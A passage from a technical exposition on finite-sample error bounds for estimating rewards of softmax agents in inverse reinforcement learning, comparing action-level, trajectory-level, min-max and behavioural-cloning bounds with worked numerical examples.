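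With one state and one-hot features, $n\|g\|^2_{F^{-1}}$ is Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the sum over actions of (count − expected count)² / expected count. For the sample with counts of 650, 255 and 95, it equals 1.05, so the score has length 0.032. The error $\|\Delta\|_F$ is also 0.032, so in this norm the error in the estimate is almost the same size as the noise in the score.

### How quickly the curvature can change

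To turn this into a theorem, we need to know how much the curvature can change between the truth and the estimate. Let $S$ be the largest error in any value difference:

$$S=\max_{i,a,b}\big|\Delta^\top\big(\phi(s_i,a)-\phi(s_i,b)\big)\big|$$

Take any quantity $x_a$ that depends on the action, and write $\Delta_a$ for the error in the value of action $a$. As the weights move from $\theta^*$ to $\hat\theta$, the variance of $x$ under the choice probabilities changes at the rate

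$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,(x_a-\bar x)^2\,(\Delta_a-\bar\Delta)$$

where the bars denote averages under the same probabilities. No $\Delta_a-\bar\Delta$ is larger than $S$, so the variance changes at a relative rate of at most $S$. Over the whole path it can therefore change by a factor of at most $e^S$, which gives, in every direction,

$$e^{-S}F(\theta^*)\;\preceq\;F(\theta)\;\preceq\;e^{S}F(\theta^*)$$

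In the sample above $S$ is 0.077, so the curvature changes by at most 8 percent.

A function whose third derivative is limited by its second in this way is called pseudo-self-concordant. In *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, Ostrovskii and Bach (2018) base their analysis on this property and on self-concordance, an older, related property from optimisation theory. Their examples include logistic regression, which is the case of two options. *FIRAL* (2024) proves the property for any number of options.

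Averaging the lower limit along the path turns the earlier comparison of the estimate with the truth into

$$\frac{1-e^{-S}}{S}\,\|\Delta\|_F\;\le\;\|g\|_{F^{-1}}$$

There are two ways to finish the bound. The first is to use the largest possible $S$, which is $4LB$ because two allowed weight vectors are at most $2B$ apart and two feature vectors at most $2L$. The error is then at most $1+4LB$ times the score, at any sample size. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound of this kind for trajectory data. The factor is 6.7 in the running example. It grows linearly in $LB$, whereas $1/\kappa$ grows exponentially, but part of the dependence on the reward range has moved into the norm.

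The second way uses the fact that $S$ is small when the error is small. Let $M$ be the greatest length, in the norm of $F^{-1}$, of any feature difference in the observed states. Then $S\le M\|\Delta\|_F$, and solving for the error gives

$$\|\Delta\|_F\;\le\;-\frac1M\log\big(1-M\|g\|_{F^{-1}}\big)\qquad\text{if }M\|g\|_{F^{-1}}<1$$

When $M\|g\|_{F^{-1}}$ is small, the right-hand side is close to the score, and $\kappa$ no longer appears in the leading term. Because of the condition on the right, the bound applies only once $n$ passes a threshold. In the example, $M$ is 3.90, and for the sample above the bound on the error is 0.035, while the true error is 0.032.

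A guarantee for all but 5 percent of samples also needs a limit on the length of the score. After 1,000 choices, a Bernstein inequality for vectors limits that length to less than 0.145, so the error is at most 0.21 in the norm of $F$ and 0.51 in the norm of $\Sigma$. The threshold for this bound is about 390 choices, whereas the published bound needs about 3.3 million before it improves on ignoring the data. Computing the new bound requires $F$ at the true weights, so it shows the method's accuracy in a known example, but an observer has to estimate $F$.

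Ostrovskii and Bach prove a general error bound for states drawn at random. If the model is correct and $n$ passes a threshold, the squared error in the Fisher norm is at most a constant times $(\sqrt d+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)})^2/n$. The constant depends on how heavy the tails of the data are. This threshold is of order $\rho d^2$, up to logarithms and similar constants, where $\rho$ compares the spread of the features with the curvature at the truth. A stronger assumption about the features near the true weights reduces it to roughly the larger of $\rho d$ and $d\log d$.

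Other work applies the same tools to several options. *Extensions of the regret-minimization algorithm for optimal design* (2025) derives high-probability bounds on the prediction loss of multi-class logistic regression, assuming that the curvature stays positive near the true parameters. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (2026) studies decision processes whose transition probabilities are given by a softmax, and uses self-concordance to enclose a nonconvex confidence set in a convex one.

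### Where the range of rewards comes back

The value of an action that the agent almost never takes is hard to estimate, whichever norm we use. This difficulty shows up in the smallest eigenvalue of $F$ (leaving out undetermined directions), which controls both the threshold and the conversion to other norms. In the running example, $F$ is at least 0.178 times $\Sigma$, so an error can be up to 2.4 times as long in the norm of $\Sigma$ as in the norm of $F$.

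If the best action in a state is worth $R$ more than the worst, the worst has probability at least $e^{-R}/|A|$, so the threshold can grow roughly as $e^R$. For an agent with the same underlying values but a temperature of 0.25, the weights are 4, 0 and -4, and the threshold rises from 390 choices to about 85,000. The number of choices required by the published bound would rise by a factor of more than $10^{14}$. The new threshold depends on the agent's actual values, while the published bound depends on the range the observer allows.

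Ostrovskii and Bach make the same distinction about $\rho$. The only general upper bound on $\rho$ is exponential in the largest allowed value, and an adversary can choose data for which $\rho$ is that large. But for two options with normally distributed features, $\rho$ grows only as the cube of the size of the true values, because near-ties keep occurring and provide a lot of information about the weights.

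Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, further improve the dependence on signal strength for normally distributed features. They also point out that some exponential dependence is unavoidable if the features are assumed only to have light tails. A stronger signal makes the direction of the weight vector easier to estimate, but it can make the length harder to estimate, and the fitted model tends to be overconfident. An observer estimating rewards may therefore learn the relative importance of fuel and time well before learning the scale of either.

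### Standard errors and intervals

In practice, an observer with plenty of data would use the large-sample formula. The steps are to fit the model, compute the Fisher information at the estimate and invert it:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n F(\hat\theta)^{-1}$$

The difference in value between actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ is $c^\top\theta$, where $c=\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,b)$. Its estimate has standard error $\sqrt{c^\top F(\hat\theta)^{-1}c/n}$, and an approximate 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With one state and one-hot features, the standard error is $\sqrt{1/n_a+1/n_b}$, where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of times the agent took the two actions. The table compares the standard errors at the true weights with the results from the sample.

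| Gap | Truth | True standard error | Estimate | Estimated standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top to middle | 1 | 0.075 | 0.936 | 0.074 | 0.79 to 1.08 |
| Middle to bottom | 1 | 0.123 | 0.987 | 0.120 | 0.75 to 1.22 |
| Top to bottom | 2 | 0.112 | 1.923 | 0.110 | 1.71 to 2.14 |

The root-mean-square error in the norm of $\Sigma$ is about 0.086, roughly 1,500 times smaller than the bound of 133. These intervals are for choice values, and intervals for rewards require a further step.

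Each interval separately has a 5 percent chance of missing the true value difference. To cover every value difference at once, the observer can replace 1.96 with the square root of the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is 2.45 when there are two determined directions.

The formula relies on the model being right and the choices being independent. The sandwich estimator relaxes the first requirement:

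$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n F(\hat\theta)^{-1}\,\hat G\,F(\hat\theta)^{-1}$$

Here $\hat G$ is the average outer product of the gradients from single choices. If the model is right, $\hat G$ and $F$ agree in large samples and the formula reduces to the previous one. When the model is wrong, Ostrovskii and Bach's error bounds replace $d$ with an effective dimension, the trace of $F^{-1}G$, which measures the same discrepancy between $G$ and $F$.

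The observer allows for dependence by summing the gradients within each trajectory before forming $\hat G$. Suppose the agent repeats every choice once out of habit, so that 1,000 records contain only 500 independent choices. The ordinary standard error for top against bottom stays at 0.112, while the grouped version gives the correct value of about 0.159.

A sandwich estimator corrects the width of an interval but not its centre. Suppose the true values are 1, 0.5 and -1, and the observer fits a model that assumes they are evenly spaced. The model's single weight, which is its estimate of both gaps, converges to 0.83, while the true gaps are 0.5 and 1.5. After 1,000 choices the sandwich standard error is 0.042, slightly below the ordinary 0.045, so an interval of two standard errors around 0.83 contains neither true gap.

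The bootstrap gives an interval without the covariance formula. The observer draws $n$ choices from the data with replacement, refits the model, repeats this a thousand times or more, and computes an interval from the spread of the estimates. If the data are dependent, the observer should resample whole trajectories. Rare actions cause problems here too. If bottom appears only three times in the data, about 5 percent of the resamples will omit it, and their unconstrained estimates will be infinite.

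In small samples, it is safer to keep every parameter value that fits nearly as well as the best one. In the earlier sample of ten choices, with seven top, three middle and no bottom, the standard error for bottom is infinite, but the likelihood still drops if bottom's reward is set too high. A 95 percent likelihood-ratio interval contains every reward gap whose total log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Here it puts top at least 1.15 above bottom, with no upper limit. The 95 percent level is only approximate with ten choices, but the interval should have only a lower limit.

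Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, give a confidence set for choices between two options that is valid for any number of choices $n$ at least as large as the number of features $d$. The set contains every weight vector whose total log-likelihood is within $d\log(en/d)+\log(1/\delta)$ of the best. It includes the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the features and true weights are, even when the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. With ten features and 1,000 choices, the cut-off is 59, compared with 9.2 from large-sample theory, so the set is about 2.5 times as wide where the log-likelihood is close to quadratic. They prove that the extra logarithmic factor is unavoidable in the worst case with three or more features, though it disappears when the features are normally distributed.

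### Testing a bound by simulation

A simulation can test both a claimed bound and the code that computes the intervals. Each repetition generates choices from a softmax with known weights, fits the model, and records the error and whether each interval contains the true value. With 2,000 repetitions at each setting, the measured coverage of a 95 percent interval has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so results between 94 and 96 percent are consistent with a correct interval.

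First vary $n$ alone, for instance over 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. The formula predicts root-mean-square errors in the running example of about 0.172, 0.086, 0.043 and 0.022. Plotted on logarithmic axes, they lie on a line with slope $-1/2$. Then fix $n$ and vary the number of actions, keeping the range of the values constant. This needs two separate experiments, because adding actions may or may not add parameters. For nearly equal values, the slopes in the norm of $\Sigma$ should be as follows:

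| What varies | Expected slope | Slope of the published bound |
|---|---|---|
| Choices $n$ | $-1/2$ | $-1/2$ |
| Actions, with shared features | 0 | 1 |
| Actions, with one value each | about $1/2$ | $3/2$ |

The experiments on actions are the informative ones, because the first row can't distinguish a tight bound from a loose one. Checking only that the error stays below the bound isn't enough, since an error below 133 in every repetition would confirm the theorem without showing how close the bound is to the actual error. Recording the score and the average curvature also helps, because their sizes show which step of the proof makes the bound looser than necessary.

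The simulation should also use a larger $B$ than the running example, where $B=\sqrt2$ equals the length of the true weights and so puts them on the edge of the allowed set. With that value, the constraint would pull many of the estimates back to the edge, and the usual standard errors would not describe them. Setting $B=5$ avoids this.

### Signs of a bad temperature, limit or sample

A wrong temperature does not affect the fit if the weights are free to change scale. If the agent in the running example had a temperature of 0.5 and the observer assumed 1, the estimates would converge to 2, 0 and -2. In a simulation, the error against the true values levels off at 1.15 instead of falling, and coverage drops towards zero. With real data, the observer would notice the mistake only if they knew some value independently, such as a price.

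A temperature that varies between states is easier to detect, because the model predicts choices that are too scattered in some states and too regular in others. Comparing predicted and observed frequencies in each state will show the problem.

If $B$ is too small, the estimate lies on the edge of the allowed set no matter how much data there is, and the fitted model doesn't reproduce the average features in the data. With $B=1$ in the running example, the error levels off at about 0.36. If the estimate stops growing when refitted with larger values of $B$, the original limit was constraining it, but if it keeps growing with $B$, some action or feature has too little data.

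The last case is the usual sign of a small sample. Other signs are a lopsided bootstrap distribution, intervals that change when the observer changes $B$, and a simulated error curve that reaches its slope of $-1/2$ only at larger $n$. The number of choices observed in each state is a better guide to whether the sample is too small than the total number. In a state like the running example, bottom never appears in 6 percent of samples of 30 choices and 1 percent of samples of 50.

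## Single actions or whole trajectories as the unit of choice

The bounds so far treat every action as a separate softmax choice. In the model of Ziebart and colleagues, the agent instead makes one softmax choice among trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. The weights in a trajectory model describe the reward directly, so the observer does not have to infer the reward from choice values. But each observation is now a whole trajectory, and any bound must account for its length.

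### Choosing among trajectories

Let a task last $H$ steps with no discounting, and suppose for now that each action leads to one certain next state. With a linear reward and a temperature of 1, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ from the starting state $s_1$ is

$$P(\xi)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{h=1}^H\theta^{*\top}\phi(s_h,a_h)\big)}{\sum_{\xi'\in\mathcal T(s_1)}\exp\big(\sum_{h=1}^H\theta^{*\top}\phi(s'_h,a'_h)\big)}$$

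where $\mathcal T(s_1)$ is the set of all trajectories that start there. There is a single denominator for the whole sequence, whereas softmax choice of actions has one in every state.

Zhu and colleagues bound the error for this model in Lemma 6.1. It is Lemma 6.3 with trajectories in place of actions. Let $N$ be the largest number of trajectories from any starting state, and let $\Sigma_{\mathcal T}$ be the difference matrix computed from the summed features of all pairs of trajectories. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

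$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal T}+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{N^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\kappa^2n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad\kappa=\tfrac12e^{-4LB}$$

An agent that makes ten choices among four actions has $4^{10}$ possible trajectories, or about 1.05 million. The bound on the error is proportional to this number, and the amount of data it requires is proportional to the square of this number, about $1.1\times10^{12}$. The observer can still fit the model without listing the trajectories, because working backwards through the states gives the softmax denominator in far fewer steps.

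Zhu and colleagues note that $N$ can be much larger than $d$ and suggest splitting each observation into pairwise comparisons to reduce the dependence on $N$. But $N$ drops out of the average squared score for the same reason that $|A|$ did. If we treat each trajectory as one action, the earlier calculation limits this average to $e^{2LB}d/2n$, provided that $L$ bounds the summed features.

The running example shows that the factor has little to do with the data. Suppose the three actions have immediate rewards of 1, 0 and -1, and the agent returns to the same state after each choice until it has made ten. There are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible trajectories. The denominator of a trajectory's probability is the tenth power of 4.086, the denominator for a single choice, so the probability is the product of ten single-choice softmax probabilities. A hundred trajectories therefore contain the same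 information as 1,000 single choices, and both models give the same estimate. With $C=1$, Lemma 6.3 bounds the estimate's error by 133, while Lemma 6.1 as printed, converted to the same norm, bounds it by about 2.6 million.

$n$ is the number of trajectories in Lemma 6.1 (here 100) and the number of choices in Lemma 6.3 (here 1,000). Comparing the two formulas at equal $n$ would therefore give the trajectory bound ten times as much data.

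### The horizon missing from the constant

The constant $\kappa$ in Lemma 6.1 is also too large for long trajectories. Zhu and colleagues reuse the limits of $-LB$ and $LB$ on the exponent from the single-action case. Those limits hold for one step, but the exponent in the trajectory model is a sum over $H$ steps, which can be anywhere between $-HLB$ and $HLB$. The argument then gives only

$$\kappa=\tfrac12e^{-4HLB}$$

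Their own lemma on comparisons between two trajectories does have the horizon in the exponent, so its absence here looks like an oversight.

The slip makes the lemma false if $L$ bounds the features of a single step. Suppose the agent's first action commits it to one of two 30-step paths, and each path has its own feature, equal to 1 at every step. Let $L=B=1$ and let the true weights be 0.354 and -0.354. The better path is then worth 21.2 more than the other, and the agent takes the worse path about once in 1.6 billion trajectories. After a million trajectories, the observer has almost certainly seen only the better path. Maximizing the likelihood then puts the weights at the edge of the allowed set, where the estimated gap is 42.4. The error is 15 in the norm of $\Sigma_{\mathcal T}$, but with $\delta=0.05$ and a negligible $\lambda$ the lemma allows only $0.49\,C$. So $C$ would have to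 be at least 31 here and larger for longer paths, which means it can't be a constant independent of the problem.

Lemma 6.1 does hold if $L$ bounds the length of the summed features and the noise step is repaired as described earlier. In the repeated three-action example, $L$ then rises from 1 to 10 and $\kappa$ falls from 0.00175 to about $10^{-25}$. The error bound becomes roughly $3\times10^{28}$, while the estimate is typically off by 0.09.

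### When the models agree

Whether the trajectory model and the action model describe the same agent depends on which $Q$ the agent uses. Suppose three paths have the same total reward. One begins with the action "left". The other two begin with "right" and split at the next step into "up" and "down".

| Path | Softmax over trajectories | Softmax on optimal $Q$ | Softmax on soft $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
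| Left | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Right, then up | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Right, then down | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The optimal $Q$ of "left" and "right" is the same because the best path after each is equally good. An agent that applies softmax to the optimal $Q$ therefore chooses evenly between them, and after "right" it chooses evenly between "up" and "down". The soft $Q$ of "right" is higher than that of "left" by $\log 2$, the entropy of the later choice between "up" and "down". An agent that uses the soft $Q$ therefore favours "right" by 2 to 1, and each of the three paths has probability 1/3.

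An observer who fits the trajectory model to an agent that uses optimal $Q$ will conclude that the left path is better than either of the others by $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. More data won't correct this error. If $k$ equally good paths began with "right", the error would be $\log k$.

This is the bicycle and pony problem again. If "up" and "down" are two ways around the same hedge, an agent that cares only about where it ends up has little reason to go right two times in three. Using the optimal $Q$ avoids the problem here because the duplicates appear one step later, but it would count them separately if they were available at the first step. But if the agent learns something new about each option just before choosing, as in Rust's model, having two options later is better than having one.

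The agreement between soft $Q$ and the trajectory model is general when transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. Write $V_h$ for the soft value with the steps from $h$ onwards still to come, and set $V_{H+1}=0$. At each step, the log-probability of the action is its soft $Q$ minus the soft value of the state:

$$\log\pi_h(a_h|s_h)=r(s_h,a_h)+V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-V_h(s_h)$$

When we add these up over the trajectory, each $V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ cancels against the same term with the opposite sign at the next step. Only the first value survives:

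$$\prod_{h=1}^H\pi_h(a_h|s_h)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{h=1}^Hr(s_h,a_h)\big)}{\exp(V_1(s_1))}$$

The probabilities of all trajectories from $s_1$ must add up to one, so $\exp(V_1(s_1))$ equals the denominator of the trajectory model, and the two models are identical.

Discounting breaks the cancellation, since $\gamma V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ no longer offsets $V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and three paths of reward zero, softmax on soft $Q$ gives the left path a probability of 0.349 and the others 0.326 each. A trajectory model with discounted rewards still corresponds to a softmax agent, but the agent's temperature rises by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at every step, so with $\gamma=0.9$ it is 2.9 times as high at the eleventh choice as at the first.

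### What random transitions change

When an action can lead to several states, the probability of a trajectory depends on luck as well as on choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, extended their approach to such environments. One common version of the model, which Ding and Xue (2022), in *X-MEN*, write out, multiplies the exponential of the trajectory's reward by the probability of its transitions and divides by one overall constant:

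$$P(\xi)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_hr(s_h,a_h)\Big)\prod_hP(s_{h+1}|s_h,a_h)$$

This formula describes an agent that acts as if good outcomes were more likely than they are. Suppose the agent can accept or decline a free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing, and that its reward is 0.5 per unit of money. Accepting the ticket has an expected reward of 0.5, so an agent that uses soft $Q$ accepts it with probability 0.62. In the trajectory model, the winning trajectory has weight $0.1\times e^5=14.8$, the losing one 0.9 and declining 1. The model therefore predicts that the agent accepts the ticket with probability 0.94 and that 94 percent of accepted tickets win. No policy could produce that win rate, because a ticket wins with probability 1/10 whatever the agent does.

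In effect, the formula values an action by $\log\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)e^{V(s')}$ instead of the average of $V(s')$. This is never smaller than the average, and it can be much larger when there is a small chance of a very good outcome.

Some papers use the two models interchangeably. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Pignat and colleagues, 2020) ranks demonstrations in two ways, by total reward and by the product of the soft policy's action probabilities, and presents both as following from the probability of the trajectory. Under random transitions, these are different quantities. Even with deterministic transitions, they can rank demonstrations from different starting states differently, because the product also depends on $V_1(s_1)$. In the paper's simulated tasks, both rankings led to similar final errors.

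For the soft-$Q$ agent, we can repeat the telescoping argument with random transitions. Its $Q$ contains the average value of the next state, while the next term in the sum contains the value of the state that actually occurred. Each step therefore leaves behind a surprise,

$$V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\sum_{s'}P(s'|s_h,a_h)V_{h+1}(s')$$

In the lottery, the surprise is 4.5 when the ticket wins and -0.5 when it loses. Surprises average zero over many trajectories but not in any particular sample.

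### Maximum likelihood and min-max estimation

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use these surprises to connect maximum likelihood with another way of estimating a reward. Min-max inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward under which the observed behaviour falls least short of the best possible. Let $J^*(\theta)$ be the highest expected reward plus entropy that any policy can reach under the weights $\theta$, and let $\hat\Phi$ be the summed features of a trajectory, averaged over the data. The observer minimises

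$$\ell_{\mathrm{MM}}(\theta)=J^*(\theta)-\theta^\top\hat\Phi$$

For any fixed policy, the expected reward plus entropy is a linear function of $\theta$ plus a constant. $J^*$ is the maximum of these functions, so the objective is convex. At an unconstrained minimum, the fitted soft policy collects the same features on average as the agent did. Computing $J^*$ requires knowing the transition probabilities.

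At a temperature of 1, the average negative log-likelihood of a trajectory under the soft-$Q$ model is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ML}}(\theta)=\ell_{\mathrm{MM}}(\theta)+\text{the average total surprise per trajectory}$$

where the total includes the difference between $V_1(s_1)$ and its average over starting states. With unlimited data the surprises average out, and the two methods choose the same reward. With deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state there are no surprises, so the methods agree on every sample. If only the starting state is random, they still agree once the observer computes $J^*$ from the observed starting states. With random transitions, the two objectives can have different minima on the same data.

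The surprises also explain why the likelihood can be nonconvex. In the counterexample of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the agent starts in state $x$. Action $a$ leads to state $y$, and action $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. At the second step, action $a$ earns $\theta_x$ in state $x$ and $\theta_y$ in state $y$, and nothing else earns a reward. The data are a single trajectory in which the agent takes $b$, reaches $y$ and takes $a$.

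| $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ | Negative log-likelihood | Min-max objective |
|---|---|---|
| $(2,4)$ | 1.292 | 0.346 |
| $(-1,3)$, the midpoint | 1.643 | 0.275 |
| $(-4,2)$ | 1.480 | 0.426 |

In this example, the negative log-likelihood is higher at the midpoint between two points than at either of them, so it is not convex, and a search that only moves downhill may stop at a poor solution. Troussard and colleagues describe the log-likelihood as concave, but the example shows that this is not always true.

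There is also an equivalence in the opposite direction that holds for any transitions. Fitting a set of policies by maximum likelihood is the same as min-max estimation over the rewards $\log\pi(a|s)$. The soft values are all zero under such a reward, so the next state's soft value always equals its expectation. Cao and colleagues' formula gives these rewards when $v$ is zero.

### A bound without the number of trajectories

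Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then bound the error of the min-max estimate $\hat\theta$. Their Theorem 4.3 assumes $n$ independent trajectories of a fixed number of steps, a linear reward, weights of bounded norm, and summed features of norm at most $G$. Let $\theta_*$ be the best-fitting weights, which are the true weights if the model is correct. At a temperature of 1, the curvature of the objective at $\theta_*$ is the Fisher information of a whole trajectory, $F_*$. The theorem also requires the smallest eigenvalue of $F_*$, $\lambda_*$, to be positive.

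The amount of noise enters through the effective dimension,

$$d_*=\operatorname{tr}\big(\operatorname{Cov}(\Phi)\,F_*^{-1}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the summed features of one trajectory by the agent. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_*\|_{F_*}^2\;\le\;C\left(\frac{d_*\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{G^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\lambda_*n^2}\right)$$

once $n$ exceeds a constant times $A^2d_*\log(1/\delta)/\lambda_*$. To define $A$, compare the features the agent can expect after each of its actions with those it could expect on average before choosing. $A$ limits the length of these differences when summed over a trajectory, and it is at most $2HG$. A companion result needs no threshold but has a larger factor in front.

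The proof uses self-concordance to control how fast the curvature changes, as it does for single actions. The noise term is the difference between the average features in the data and their true average. A vector Bernstein inequality bounds this term, which is why the theorem multiplies $d_*$ by $\log(1/\delta)$ instead of adding the two. Following the constants through the proof gives about 10 and 80 for the two terms and 20 for the threshold, with $\log(2/\delta)$ in place of $\log(1/\delta)$ because the cited inequality contains that 2.

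The fast rates in the paper's title refer to the squared error, which falls as $1/n$. The error itself therefore falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as in Lemmas 6.1 and 6.3. These rates are fast compared with earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning, which typically fell as $1/\sqrt n$ and grew with the square of the horizon, or needed strong assumptions about how widely the expert explores.

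The theorem does not contain the number of possible actions or possible trajectories, and both may be infinite. If the model is correct and the transitions and starting state are fixed, then $d_*=d$ and the main term does not contain the horizon. In the repeated three-action example, $F_*$ is ten times the Fisher information of one choice. For $n$ trajectories, the squared error is about $2/n$ in the norm of $F_*$, or $2/(10n)$ in the norm for one choice. A hundred trajectories therefore count as 1,000 choices.

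Random transitions increase $d_*$ because the covariance of $\Phi$ is then the sum of $F_*$, which comes from the agent's choices, and a second matrix, which comes from the randomness of the transitions. In the lottery, maximum likelihood uses how often the agent takes the ticket, while the min-max method uses how much money the agent wins. Here $d=1$ but $d_*$ is about 25. After 1,000 trajectories, the typical error in the weight of 0.5 is about 0.07 for maximum likelihood and 0.33 for the min-max estimate. The min-max method is convex but less accurate here, and its estimate is the only one of the two that the theorem covers under random transitions.

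An observer can sometimes avoid the extra noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for a fixed policy, potential shaping can remove exactly the part of the variance that comes from transitions. In the lottery, the observer would record each ticket at its expected payout of 1 instead of its actual payout, and the two methods would then give the same estimate.

### What the smallest eigenvalue hides

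The theorem needs no separate assumption that the agent explores, but poor exploration makes $\lambda_*$ small. Suppose a feature is 1 for only one action in one state, and 0 otherwise. The agent reaches that state at most once per trajectory, with probability $q$. If transitions are deterministic, the Fisher information about the feature's weight is the variance of a quantity that is 1 with probability at most $q$ and 0 otherwise, so $\lambda_*$ is at most $q$. If the agent visits the state in one trajectory out of 10,000, the threshold is at least on the order of 10,000 trajectories.

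A wide range of rewards has the same effect. In the example with two paths of 30 steps, the agent takes the worse path so rarely that the threshold is about five billion trajectories, even without its numerical constant. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee after a million trajectories, when the estimated gap is in fact still twice the true one.

The threshold can also exaggerate the difficulty of long trajectories. In the repeated three-action example, $\lambda_*$ grows in proportion to the number of choices in a trajectory, but $A^2$ grows with its square, because $A$ allows for all the deviations in a trajectory pointing the same way. The same data give the same estimate whether we treat them as single choices or as trajectories of ten, but the threshold, leaving out the constant, is about 100 choices in the first case and about 1,000 trajectories, or 10,000 choices, in the second.

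A whole trajectory is still the safer unit when its choices depend on each other, as they did for the agent that repeated every choice out of habit.

### Copying the policy instead

Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to the expert's actions, without estimating a reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study how its error depends on the horizon. They define error as the expert's expected reward minus the copied policy's. The observer picks a policy from a finite set $\Pi$ that contains the expert's, so $\log|\Pi|$ plays roughly the role of $d$. As before, $n$ is the number of trajectories. Total reward per trajectory lies between 0 and $R$.

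The older analysis counts the steps at which the copy disagrees with a deterministic expert. The share of such steps is at most of order $\log|\Pi|/n$. Longer trajectories do not improve this bound, because steps in the same trajectory are dependent. A single mistake can take the copy somewhere the expert never went and spoil the rest of the trajectory, so the loss in reward may be as large as $RH\log|\Pi|/n$. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R=H$ and the loss grows with $H^2$.

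Foster and colleagues show that the horizon factor disappears if the observer minimises the negative log-likelihood and analyses whole trajectories. For a deterministic expert that uses the same policy at every step, the loss is then of order

$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

If the policy can be chosen independently at each step, the bound again includes a factor of $H$, and $\log|\Pi|$ is replaced by its largest value for a single step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss as a fraction of total reward did not grow with the horizon, and in the game it fell slightly. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

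A softmax agent chooses actions randomly, and Foster and colleagues prove that for random experts, the number of trajectories needed must grow quadratically with the horizon $H$ when total reward can be as large as $H$. A rough calculation gives the same quadratic growth. If a trajectory model with $d$ parameters is fitted to $n$ trajectories, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted distributions over trajectories is about $d/2n$. Pinsker's inequality then limits the loss in reward to about $\tfrac R2\sqrt{d/n}$, where $R$ is the maximum total reward. With $R=H$, keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ takes about $H^2d/4\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. The growth can be linear if the agent can recover from a bad action with limited loss of reward.

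Behavioural cloning and min-max estimation have the same rate in the number of trajectories. Foster and colleagues bound the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, by a term of order $1/n$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, once the estimate is close enough to $\theta_*$, the squared Hellinger distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the squared error in the norm of $F_*$ are within constant factors of each other. A small error in that norm therefore guarantees that the fitted agent behaves like the observed one, but little else by itself.

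The link is even closer under deterministic transitions, where estimating the reward by the min-max method is behavioural cloning restricted to policies that are soft-optimal for some allowed reward. Modelling the reward helps because this set may need far fewer parameters than a general set of policies, but it requires the observer to know the transition probabilities and choose features that describe the reward.

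### The bounds side by side

The table shows how each bound depends on the quantities discussed above. The entry for Foster and colleagues is their result for deterministic experts that use the same policy at every step.

| | Zhu and colleagues, Lemma 6.3 | Zhu and colleagues, Lemma 6.1 | Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Theorem 4.3 | Foster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of data | One choice | One trajectory | One trajectory | One trajectory |
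| What is estimated | Weights of $Q$ | Weights of the reward | Weights of the reward | A policy |
| Measure of error | Differences in $Q$, over all pairs of actions | Differences in total reward, over all pairs of trajectories | Norm of the Fisher information of a trajectory | Expected reward lost |
| Rate | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$, above a threshold | $1/n$ |
| Number of actions | Factor of $\lvert A\rvert$, avoidable on average | Factor of $N$, up to $\lvert A\rvert^H$, avoidable on average | Only through $d_*$ and $\lambda_*$ | Only through $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ |
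| Horizon | Only through the range of $Q$ | $e^{4HLB}$ if $L$ bounds one step | Through $G$, $A$, $d_*$ and $\lambda_*$ | Only through $R$ |
| Range of rewards | $e^{4LB}$ | $e^{4LB}$ if $L$ bounds the sum | Mainly through $\lambda_*$ | Factor of $R$ |
| Transitions | Any, may be unknown | Deterministic and known | Any, but known | Any, may be unknown |
| Main assumptions | $Q$ linear, states from a fixed distribution | Reward linear, softmax over trajectories | Reward linear, $\lambda_*>0$ | $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy |

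## Turning errors in choice values into errors in rewards

The action-based bounds limit the error in choice values. To get the reward for an action, an observer has to subtract what the agent expects to gain afterwards from its choice value. The observer has to estimate those later gains from the same choices, and the errors can add up over many steps.

For an agent that plans with soft $Q$, the identity of Cao and colleagues gives every reward that fits the policy:

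$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a|s)+f(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,f(s')$$

Here $f$ is the agent's soft value, which the choices do not determine. The error in the reward therefore depends on both how the observer fixes $f$ and how well they know $\pi$.

### Fixing the free function

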